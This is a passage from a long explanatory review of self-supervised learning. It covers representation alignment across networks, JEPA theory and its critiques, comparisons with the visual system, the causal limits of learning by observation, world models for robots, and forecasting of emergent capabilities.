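after rescaling both sets of distances. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one network counts half, and the scores kept about 85 percent of their value. At τ = 0.01, where even a 1 percent mismatch cuts the weight to 0.37, they kept under 6 percent. Any score would fall under such a strict rule. The more telling result is that the advantage of larger models also faded, so scale seems to bring agreement about what is related to what, and much less agreement about distances.

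The choice of test inputs also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the network and its inputs, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain the scores.

### A theorem about shared views

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offered a proof and a recipe. Both work at LeCun's company, AMI Labs. They imagine a world with finitely many states, each of which has its own picture and its own text. One encoder trains on pairs of pictures and another on pairs of texts, and neither uses the other's data. The argument is short:

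1. If no two states share a picture, a picture is just another name for a state, so an encoder of pictures is a function of states. The same goes for texts.
2. If picture pairs and text pairs join the same states equally often, the two encoders are solving the same problem.
3. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations of it, the encoders agree up to one rotation.

The last condition holds for whitened encoders, whose outputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, as long as the last feature they keep is more stable than the first one they leave out. Luthra and colleagues' theorem requires the same gap in stability.

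Balestriero and LeCun call two captions of one scene good views to pair in training, because they share only the scene. Two corrupted copies of one caption are bad views because they also share its wording, and an encoder may use some of its outputs to represent that wording, which no picture contains.

They place next-token prediction in the second group. Its loss splits into two parts,

loss = −h·w_y + log Σ exp(h·w_v), summed over all tokens v

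where h represents the text so far, w_v is the vector for token v and y is the token that came next. The first part pulls a text towards its continuation and the second prevents collapse, much as in contrastive learning. A text and its continuation have the same author and style, so they make a poor pair for finding the scene behind the words. The algebra is exact, but the step from it to poor alignment with vision is a heuristic that Balestriero and LeCun set out to test.

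In their first test, three text encoders of the same size learned from the same captions of 29,000 photographs, and each was compared with a separately trained image encoder. The text encoder trained on good views had a neighbour score of 0.062, against 0.047 for the one trained on bad views and 0.042 for the one trained on next-token prediction. Putting two captions of the same photograph into each next-token training text raised that encoder's score by only 0.001.

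At larger scale they used the texts of 940 million web images and compared each text model with DINOv2:

| Text model | Weights | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Trained on bad views of the same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |

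The small model beat language models more than 600 times its size. A good-view model also reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, close to what next-token prediction reached after 900 million. This is the source of the headline 42-fold reduction in samples, but each good-view sample contains three texts, so the reduction in tokens is 14-fold. Balestriero and LeCun scored the next-token model only at the end of training, so it might have reached its final score much earlier.

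A more serious reservation concerns the source of the good views. Creating them requires knowing which texts describe the same picture, and two of the three texts for each web image came from a captioning program that processes the image with CLIP's vision encoder. Information from image–text training therefore entered the text model. On a smaller collection, the score was 0.107 with the program's captions and 0.060 with the original web text and a paraphrase written without the image. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this limit. It weakens the comparison with Qwen and Llama much more than the comparison between three kinds of training on identical texts.

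The representations also fall far short of the theorem's match up to a single rotation. After the best fit, the cosine similarity between a photograph's representation and its caption's averages about 0.3. With a rotation fitted on 30,000 captioned photographs, a language model tuned only on text could still produce recognisable descriptions of new photographs.

In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement between networks of the same kind. They trained JEPAs separately on different viewpoints of the same scenes and found that a linear map approximately turned one representation into the other, even when the views barely overlapped. A classifier fitted on one network could then work on the other without more training. However, both networks had the same objective and both received images.

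### When every encoder is optimal

In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objected that good views, taken literally, break the theorem's last condition. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Two good views show one scene, and in the idealised world each view determines the state completely. Both views therefore have the same state.
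2. Any function of the state gives both views the same output, so the agreement loss is zero whatever the function is.
3. The only remaining requirement is whitening, and every whitened function of the state meets it equally well.
4. Training therefore has a huge number of best solutions, and most of them are not rotations of one another.

Suppose the world has three equally likely states, A, B and C, and each encoder has one output. One encoder gives the states the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another gives them 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and zero loss. The first separates A from B, the second separates C from the other two, and their outputs are uncorrelated. Rotating a single output can only flip its sign, which doesn't turn one encoder into the other. With 60 states and 8 outputs, the best encoders form a family with 436 dimensions, 28 of which come from rotations.

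The theorem still holds whenever its condition is met. If pairs join different but related states, such as two moments of one event, some features can be more stable than others and the condition can be met. But Li points out that the pairs in the caption experiments are supposed to show the same scene, and for those pairs the condition fails unless the encoder has almost as many outputs as the world has states.

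This argument doesn't apply to real captions, because they don't meet the theorem's idealised assumptions. A caption describes only part of a scene, so two captions of the same picture agree more reliably about some things than others, and training can rank them by that reliability. This may be why shortening captions helped in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments. The right caption came first for 24.6 percent of photographs when the views were shortened captions, and for 18.5 percent when they were whole captions.

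One of their results still holds. Two whitened encoders with k outputs differ, after the best rotation, by at least 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of an encoder's output that the scene explains, taken from the encoder with the lower share. For k = 32, they estimated ρ at 0.80 for good views and 0.61 for next-token prediction, which gives minimum errors of about 13 and 25. The measured errors were 33.5 and 40.3. The formula shows how much wording raises the minimum error, but a high ρ does not guarantee agreement, since Li's encoders have ρ = 1 and can still be as far apart as whitened encoders can be.

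Li accepts the experiments as evidence that good views align better than the alternatives, but sets aside the 42-fold figure because it comes from a single checkpoint and mixes different definitions of a sample.

### When the Gaussian penalty rewards irrelevant detail

The networks in these experiments used SIGReg instead of exact whitening, which causes a separate problem. In *Good Views Are Not Enough*, Xu (2026) constructs a world with two scenes and two equally likely views of each. An encoder that responds only to the scene can output only two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. An encoder that gives one scene the values 0.1 and 1.3, and the other −0.1 and −1.3, fits the curve much better. The disagreement between views adds 0.30 to its loss, but its total is still below 0.369, while every scene-only encoder has a loss above 0.417. Every best solution therefore gives different values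 to two views of the same scene. Swapping the two values within one scene then produces another best solution, and no rotation turns the first into the second.

Adding exact whitening doesn't remove the problem. In a larger example with 512 outputs, encoders that kept only the scene had a loss of 2.18, while one that kept only the irrelevant detail had a loss of 1.27. Xu designed these worlds to make the point, and half the examples in the larger one come from two scenes. We therefore can't infer from them how much irrelevant detail an ordinary LeJEPA keeps. But they do rule out a general proof that good views are sufficient.

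Detail that two views of a scene do not share may also be worth keeping. In another of Xu's tests, the next token depended on both the scene and a detail of this kind. Predictions from a JEPA whose output followed the scene almost perfectly had a loss of 0.97 bits, barely better than tossing a coin, while a network trained on the token itself had a loss of 0.56. When the token depended on the scene alone, the JEPA did slightly better than the network. A high alignment score is therefore a poor measure of a language model's quality, and the table above gives no evidence that the 109-million-weight model could replace Qwen.

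### Networks and the visual system

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains in a similar way. They show an animal photographs, record how strongly its neurons respond, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers a network computes for the same photographs to each neuron's responses. Then they test the fit on photographs they left out.

For years the best models of the primate visual system were networks trained on about a million labelled photographs, which no infant receives. In *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream* (2021), Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues compared networks trained without labels with recordings from monkeys in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, the intermediate area V4, and IT, where many neurons respond to whole objects. Contrastive networks predicted neurons in all three areas as well as supervised networks did, according to *A self-supervised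 domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, which reached similar conclusions about people. Networks trained to rebuild their input, predict the next video frame or add colour to pictures did worse.

Contrastive networks matched mouse visual cortex substantially better than supervised ones did. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found the best match with fairly shallow networks that processed low-resolution images, and suggests that a mouse needs general-purpose vision more than the ability to categorize what it sees.

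The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces or to places, and some researchers have taken these as evidence of specialised mechanisms. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* found units with similar preferences in networks trained on varied pictures without labels. Disabling different groups of units impaired different abilities. The units also predicted responses in the brain's face regions better than a network trained only on faces did. This suggests that a general training objective and varied pictures may be enough to produce specialised regions.

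Later work found a smaller role for the training objective. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks with scans of people looking at photographs. When other factors were equal, networks with different architectures and objectives predicted brain responses about equally well. The choice of training pictures made the largest consistent difference. Many networks scored about the same although their representations clearly differed, so Conwell and colleagues suspected that the usual method of comparison is too flexible. It predicts each brain response with a weighted sum of thousands of network values, and such a sum can fit the same response in many ways. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a brain and a network organise pictures alike.

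*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks approach one shared representation, larger models should match brain data better than smaller ones, and so should models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of input. In vision, the prediction about size has some support. Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3 networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time and on different kinds of pictures, and reported in 2025 that all three factors affected how well the networks matched brain data. The largest networks trained on the most human-centred pictures came closest. They matched early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex only after much more training.

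*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) uses neural data alone to look for a space that different people's brains share. It uses networks only to check the result, so it avoids the flexible fit from networks to neurons.

### One child's recordings

The networks in most of these comparisons trained on far more varied pictures than any child sees. Zhuang and colleagues also trained their networks on video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. Their abstract still describes the results as brain-like, though the networks trained this way predicted neural responses somewhat less well.

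In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on both video and speech from one child's life. They used 61 hours of video recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking time, and paired some 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. They used a contrastive loss to train the network to match each frame with the words spoken at that moment. Nobody marked which object a word referred to, and the speaker was often talking about something out of view.

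To test the network, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6 percent of the time across 22 words, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with text, scored 66.7 percent. When the researchers scrambled which words went with which frames, the network's accuracy fell to about chance, so it had learned from words and objects occurring together.

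The network's accuracy over 64 words was only 34.7 percent on clean pictures of objects that were not in the child's video. It had learned a rough link between some words and how the things they name usually looked in one household, which is well short of a child's understanding of the words. Its task was easier than a baby's because it received written words and did not have to find them in a stream of sound. But it was also harder, because the network processed still frames, could not follow an action over time, and could not point at things or ask about them.

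That year Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, also at New York University, trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without words or labels. Across a range of tests, the best network reached about 70 percent of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Generative models trained on the same video could complete the outline and colour of a partly hidden object but did badly on fine detail. Training on recordings from two other children gave very similar results.

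## What can a system not learn by observation alone?

The network trained on one child's recordings learned from images and speech, but it could not run experiments, such as knocking a cup off a table to see what would happen. Critics of self-supervised learning consider this kind of limitation serious, arguing that passive data cannot teach a system cause and effect, what words refer to, or how to act. Their argument is strongest for cause and effect, where a theorem supports it.

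### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a survey asks people whether they take a vitamin and whether they are healthy:

| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vitamin | 40% | 10% |
| Does not take it | 10% | 40% |

Two quite different worlds produce these figures.

- In the first, people toss a coin to decide whether to take the vitamin, and it works. Of those who take it, 80 percent are healthy, against 20 percent of the others.
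- In the second, the vitamin does nothing. Half the people are healthy for other reasons, and 80 percent of the healthy take vitamins, against 20 percent of the unhealthy.

Now the government gives everyone the vitamin. In the first world 80 percent of people end up healthy, and in the second 50 percent. A network trained to predict health from vitamin use would give vitamin takers a 0.8 probability of being healthy in both worlds. Its loss would be 0.72 bits per person, the lowest possible, and you could not tell from another billion survey answers which world they came from.

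The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* sorts questions into three levels, which researchers call the ladder of causation. The lowest is seeing (what can we learn about a disease from a symptom?), the second is doing (will aspirin cure my headache?), and the third is imagining (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?).

Experiments don't settle questions at the top level either. In the first world, a trial would find that 80 percent of people are healthy with the vitamin and 20 percent without it. The vitamin might help 60 percent of people, while 20 percent are healthy and 20 percent unhealthy whether or not they take it. Or it might help 80 percent and harm the other 20. Both explanations fit the trial, but the probability that a healthy person who took the vitamin owes their health to it is 0.75 under the first and 1 under the second.

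Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem in 2022. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), it shows that observations do not fully determine the results of interventions for almost all causal models. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes exceptions in which a further source of randomness can reveal which of two events causes the other, for instance if one event always follows another but sometimes also happens without it.

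### Why text partly escapes

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the theorem that systems trained only on observational data, including nearly all current language models, are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". On this view, any causal reasoning they seem to do comes from regularities in their training data rather than from real causal understanding.

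The theorem is sound, but it applies to records of a world in which nobody intervened, and a library also contains reports of interventions. Suppose the training text includes the sentence "We gave the vitamin to ten people chosen at random, and eight were healthy." The network is trained to predict this sentence like any other, but it describes an intervention. The first world produces that result with a probability proportional to 0.8⁸ × 0.2², and the second with one proportional to 0.5¹⁰. The sentence therefore moves the odds between the two worlds from 1 to 1, where a billion survey answers would leave them, to about 7 to 1.

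People learn most of what they know about medicine in the same way, without running the trials themselves. Calling the result "regularities in the training data" does not rule out causal knowledge. The paper allows that a learner can answer causal questions with supplementary causal knowledge, and textbooks contain a great deal of it.

Text partly overcomes the limits of observation, but it covers only the interventions that someone has tried and described, plus whatever follows from known mechanisms. Training also rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If half the pages about a vitamin contain false claims about what it cures, then to predict the text well, a model has to reproduce those claims in the contexts where they would appear.

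This limit matters more for raw video and robot recordings, which come with fewer explanations. A skilled operator demonstrating a task rarely misses the cup, so a model trained on such demonstrations has little evidence about what happens after a miss. *OpenWAM*, a robotics project at Stanford, reports that models of how a robot's surroundings respond improve when the outcomes of actions the demonstrators did not take are added to the demonstrations.

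### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment in which an octopus stands for a language model. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus, which is highly intelligent but has never seen land, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts in and answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) restates the argument as a claim that harder questions must expose the octopus's shallow understanding.

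Part of the conclusion follows from how Bender and Koller define meaning, as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that a system that deals only with the forms of language then fails to understand by definition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an expression's standing meaning, which stays the same across uses, from what a particular speaker means by it. Text contains a good deal of information about standing meaning, even if the speaker's purpose can't be learned from it.

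The prediction about the bear is a separate matter, and it has not held up well. Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has trained on survival manuals, zoology and many stories about people in trouble.

### A proof about programs

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) treats the dispute mathematically by replacing English with a programming language. A learner sees only the text of programs and never runs one. But programmers write checks such as "assert x == 3", which usually hold, so the text contains hints about the values of expressions. The paper gives the learner the best possible version of these hints by letting it ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always giving it the right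 answer.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can give two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same value. For "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value, which is "8", and stores that string's position as the representation. "4+4" leads to the same position, so it gets the same representation.

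If values depend on context, the learner can fail. Suppose every program sets a number n and checks whether n is less than M, where M is a secret number that may be infinite. The learner tries n = 10, then 1,000, then a million, and the check is true each time. M could still be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. If it is infinite, no finite number of questions can show that.

Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, though they acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages. But the difficulty doesn't seem specific to text. A person who could run the programs would also test one value of n at a time and would be just as stuck. The result also applies only if the learner must give perfect answers for numbers of any size. With an upper limit of a million, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions, as Merrill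 and colleagues note in principle.

### Colours, cities and bananas

Models trained only on text learn some of the structure of the things that words refer to. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that such models arrange colour words in a pattern that resembles how people perceive the colours, and that the resemblance is closer for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted linear probes to Llama 2's representations of place names and used them to predict the places' approximate latitudes and longitudes.

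A system may learn how things relate to each other and still lack anything that ties what it has learned to the world, just as a map can show every distance correctly without anything tying the dot marked "Nairobi" to the city. But it takes only a few known points to match a good map to real locations. In the experiment with a fitted rotation described earlier, 30,000 captioned photographs were enough for a text-tuned language model to produce recognisable descriptions of new pictures.

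In *Augustinian BabyLM*, Bylinina (2026) measured how much a very small language model misses by learning from text alone. A language model normally starts training with a random list of numbers for each word. Bylinina instead gave many words a starting list computed from pictures of what they name, using image encoders trained without any text. This model and an ordinary copy with random starting lists then trained on the same text of about 10 million words, roughly what a child hears.

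The pictures helped with knowledge of what objects are like. On a test of whether the model prefers "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green", scores rose by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points across three random seeds, and on a standard test of object properties they rose by an average of 1.3 points. Grammar scores did not improve consistently. It isn't clear that the effect comes from the pictured words themselves, because these were also the most common words, and after a correction for frequency the other nouns gained about as much. Although the intervention was mild, since the pictures affected only the model's starting point, the results suggest that what text omits here is specific and fairly small.

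In its chapter on the philosophy of understanding, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* concludes that there is no definitive reason to think such models could never understand language, and no reason to be sure that they would. Five years later that still seems fair, mostly because the two sides disagree about what counts as understanding.

### Watching or doing

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of that field, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is leaving an era of human data. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they also see progress from human data alone slowing down. They expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience", which means trying things and learning from the consequences. A person who grades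 a plan in advance can reward only what already looks good to people, but the plan's outcome can surprise everyone.

In a 2026 keynote that 雷峰网 translated, LeCun argued that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, however high a model scores in mathematics and programming. He compared the amount of public text with the visual data a young child receives. All public text comes to about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or somewhat under 10¹⁴ bytes. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours by the age of four. The child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, each carrying about one byte per second, so they have carried about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time.

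The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a byte count measures how much data a channel can carry. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before, and a video compresses far more than a book does. The comparison better supports the claim that a child gets enough data from vision to learn a lot than the claim that text contains too little.

Unlike Silver and Sutton, LeCun does not think that a learner must act to learn. He pointed out that babies under three months can hardly grasp anything, so whatever they learn about objects in that time comes largely from watching. His colleague Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, made the complaint about language more bluntly in a talk that July. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports her saying that language models learn about the world second-hand and cannot predict real physical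 forces.

The opposing view is that prediction followed by reinforcement learning is enough. In 2016 LeCun himself gave the best-known reason for that order, which is that rewards carry so little information that a large system has to learn most of what it knows without them. A verdict of success or failure after 1,000 steps carries at most one bit, while a 1,000-token text carries 4,200 at the first GPT's 4.2 bits per token. Developers of language models have followed this order ever since, and the argument from the previous sections that prediction is not limited to human level makes it more attractive. In this view, pretraining supplies the knowledge, and trial and error with checkable results supplies what nobody has written down.

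### Adding actions to a video model

A self-supervised system can learn from its own actions as well as from observation. It can record what it did and what it saw, and learn to predict what it saw from what it did. The data then include interventions, and no one has to label them.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 shows how little of this a video model may need. The model learned from 22 million samples of images and video, but according to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), its predictions at that stage do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded positions:

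predicted next representation = predictor(current representation, arm position, action)

The recordings included failures as well as successes, and nothing marked which was which. To act, the system gets a photograph of the goal and works as follows:

1. It draws 800 random actions and predicts the representation that each would lead to.
2. It keeps the actions whose predicted results lie closest to the representation of the goal, and draws new ones around them. It repeats this ten times.
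3. The robot carries out the winning action, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

The researchers tried this in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, managed 15 and 10 percent after further training on the same collection of recordings. Each figure is based on only 20 attempts. The robot also received two intermediate pictures, one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

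The model learned the effects of actions only roughly. In one example, the action the model scored highest had the right direction but about half the right length. A robot that looks again after every move can tolerate this error. It would do worse if it had to plan twenty moves without looking, and the researchers list long plans among the method's limitations.

### Learning to see and to act together

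V-JEPA 2's encoder had already learned from a huge video collection. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained encoder and predictor together from nothing but recorded images and actions, with LeJEPA's guard against collapse:

loss = ‖ predictor(z now, action) − z next ‖² + λ · SIGReg

where z is the representation of an image. The model has about 15 million weights, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a system built on the much larger DINOv2 encoder, and it did better than that system at pushing a block into position and slightly worse at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

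The model had no labels for the block, but a linear probe could recover the block's position from the representation with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with 0.90. The model's prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported but barely changed when an object switched colour. It did worst on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because SIGReg forces the representations of a world with very few variables to fill a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions. The model also needs recordings that cover the possible situations well, and it plans only a short way ahead.

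*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) adds a second task, predicting the actions themselves. During training, the network receives the true actions and predicts the next representation. It also receives actions mixed with random noise and learns to recover the robot's recorded actions. To plan, it samples candidate actions from those it has learned are likely, predicts their results, and adjusts the actions to bring the predicted results closer to the goal.

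On simulated tasks with a lot of contact between objects, such as hanging up a tool, success rose from 28.6 percent with earlier JEPAs to 89.7 percent. With goals 100 steps away, it rose from 10.9 to 46.2 percent. The earlier JEPAs already used actions as input, so these gains do not measure what actions add to a model that lacks them. The gains come mainly from choosing better actions to try. When Fu and colleagues removed the part that proposes actions and searched at random, the model did about as well as LeWorldModel at pushing a block, though it was still better with a cube.

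Recorded actions also give some protection against collapse, because the encoder cannot change them, just as a masked autoencoder cannot change the pixels it has to predict. Without SIGReg, probes could not recover the block's position from LeWorldModel's representation, while LeWAM's kept most of that information.

The advantage disappeared on physical robots, where LeWAM succeeded in 33.3 percent of attempts and Diffusion Policy, a standard method that imitates demonstrations and has no world model, succeeded in 38.9 percent. LeWAM carried out its proposed actions without planning in these trials, so they did not test whether its predictions help a real robot.

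A planner that relies on a learned model can also fail in a way that an imitator can't. It searches for the action with the best predicted result, but the model may be wrong about that action. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, with a different system that they also named LeWAM. They improved performance by searching over the random noise that the learned policy turns into actions, which keeps the search close to actions the policy would produce anyway.

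### Practice without rewards

All of these systems learned from recordings that someone else had made. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) instead let agents with simulated bodies explore without demonstrations or rewards. They applied the contrastive loss to each agent's own history. A state and action form a positive pair with a state that the agent reached later in the same run, and states from other runs serve as negatives. The network learns which actions tend to lead to which outcomes, and a second network learns to choose the action that best matches a given goal.

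Earlier work of this kind used networks of two to five layers. Wang and colleagues went up to 1,024 layers, and results on their tasks improved 2 to 50 times over four-layer networks. The improvement often came in jumps. With four layers, a simulated humanoid fell or threw itself towards its goal, and with 16 it walked upright. Faced with a wall, it collapsed with 64 layers, but with 256 it folded forward and vaulted over. These jumps are emergence with scale, and the score probably sharpens them, because it counts how long the body stays near its goal and a fall halfway earns nothing.

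The networks did not have to learn to see, because they received exact measurements of the simulated bodies' state. People also decided which quantities could count as goals. Still, the humanoid learned to vault a wall from a signal computed entirely from its own experience. This narrows the gap between LeCun's old recipe and Silver and Sutton's programme, because an agent that learns from everything that follows its actions gets far more from experience than an occasional reward.

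### What the results of 2026 settle

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. A computer has checked every step. Claude, which was first trained to predict human writing, thus helped find a proof that no author of that writing had.

The limits discussed here matter least in mathematics, because definitions and rules completely determine mathematical objects, and text can state both. The proof is therefore weak evidence about the vitamin and octopus examples, and LeCun had already set mathematical scores aside. The proof also doesn't show what self-supervision can do by itself, since Claude had gone through post-training, could check its steps by computer, and had Alpöge's guidance for part of the way. Both sides of the dispute over experience can cite the result, because Claude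 learned its mathematics in pretraining and a proof checker provides a very pure form of the feedback that Silver and Sutton emphasize.

ARC-AGI-3 more directly tests intelligence as LeCun describes it, which is what one does in an unfamiliar situation. It puts a system into new games whose rules it has to work out by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent. Later that year, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry only its own notes forward, and 99.9 percent when the test software also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and it wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules.

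A model that can act while someone is using it can run its own experiments, so it need not have learned the answer beforehand. This weakens the causal argument in practice, whatever the training data contained. The model must still have learned how to experiment, and the score cannot show whether it learned that from text or from rewards for solving other problems. The games are also more orderly than real settings such as a kitchen.

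Controlling a body is a harder case. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic writes that Claude's progress in robotics did not come from a concerted effort to train it for robots, which suggests that some of what models learn elsewhere carries over to physical tasks. But Anthropic also found that results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra's score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to coordinate a body.

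## Can developers foresee and limit what a model will learn?

Developers of self-supervised systems often find abilities they did not set out to teach, as Anthropic did with Claude's ability to work with robots. The pretraining loss doesn't specify which abilities a model should learn, so developers find out what it can do by testing it afterwards. Even then, a low score may only mean that they prompted the model poorly.

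In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked pretrained versions of Meta's Llama 3 whether claims were true and whether solutions to school mathematics problems were right. Even with a carefully tuned prompt, the models often did no better than guessing. After light further training that supplied no correct answers, they were right 91 percent of the time on the claims and 77 percent on the solutions. Researchers call such a difference the elicitation gap. Because of it, showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one.

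### Forecasting one score from others

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss fairly well, but its abilities are harder to predict. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39 percent of downstream tasks improve reliably as models grow.

One way round this is to use the many models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public pretrained models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and so on. Three numbers per model, S₁, S₂ and S₃, reproduced about 97 percent of the variation in these scores. They roughly describe general ability, reasoning and programming. The accuracy on some further task then follows

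accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), with P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where the βs and α come from fitting the formula to models that have taken the test. Within one family of models, the S numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training, and so does P.

Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to P, the natural log of the odds of a correct answer. Two weak models with accuracies of 2 and 12 percent have P ≈ −4 and −2. The next tenfold increase should raise accuracy to 50 percent, and the one after that to 88 percent. P rises in a straight line even where accuracy seems to leap, so the two weak models are enough to fit that line.

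Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that others had called emergent, including two-digit multiplication and questions in Persian. They fitted the formula only on weak models, and it closely predicted the performance of stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up that September when they checked them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. In another test, the scores of weaker models predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent over many steps, though that test included only one or two models as test cases.

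These forecasts use the strong model's own scores on the standard tests to predict its score on another test, which is useful to anyone who can't afford to run every test. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, developers must first estimate S from the planned amount of computation, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts were much worse when they predicted accuracy across model families from computation alone.

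### Forecasting a task that every model fails

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case in which all existing models score at chance. They describe performance on a task by

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. Performance stays flat until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then climbs. Fine-tuning on examples of the task moves this point, so that weaker models begin to succeed, and more examples move it further. Snell and colleagues fitted

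E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

to models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples D. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the point where a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

Researchers fitted the curve on checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and compared its forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats of the point where the ability actually appeared (a nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits). For a general knowledge exam and school mathematics, the forecast worked with about a quarter of the computation the ability needed to appear. For grammar and common-sense questions, it worked with about half.

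An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size, because loss falls slowly as models grow. Snell and colleagues forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the version with 70 billion weights. They estimated that this would take a model of about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 of that size exists, so nobody can check the forecast. Snell and colleagues also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may bring out something the weak model already has, or it may speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

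### Warnings during a training run

Developers can also watch for signs of an ability while a model trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction heads, which complete repeated sequences and depend on an earlier head that keeps track of the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The earlier head formed a median of 975 steps before the model could copy, about 15 percent of the run, and runs in which it formed sooner almost always learned to copy sooner. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

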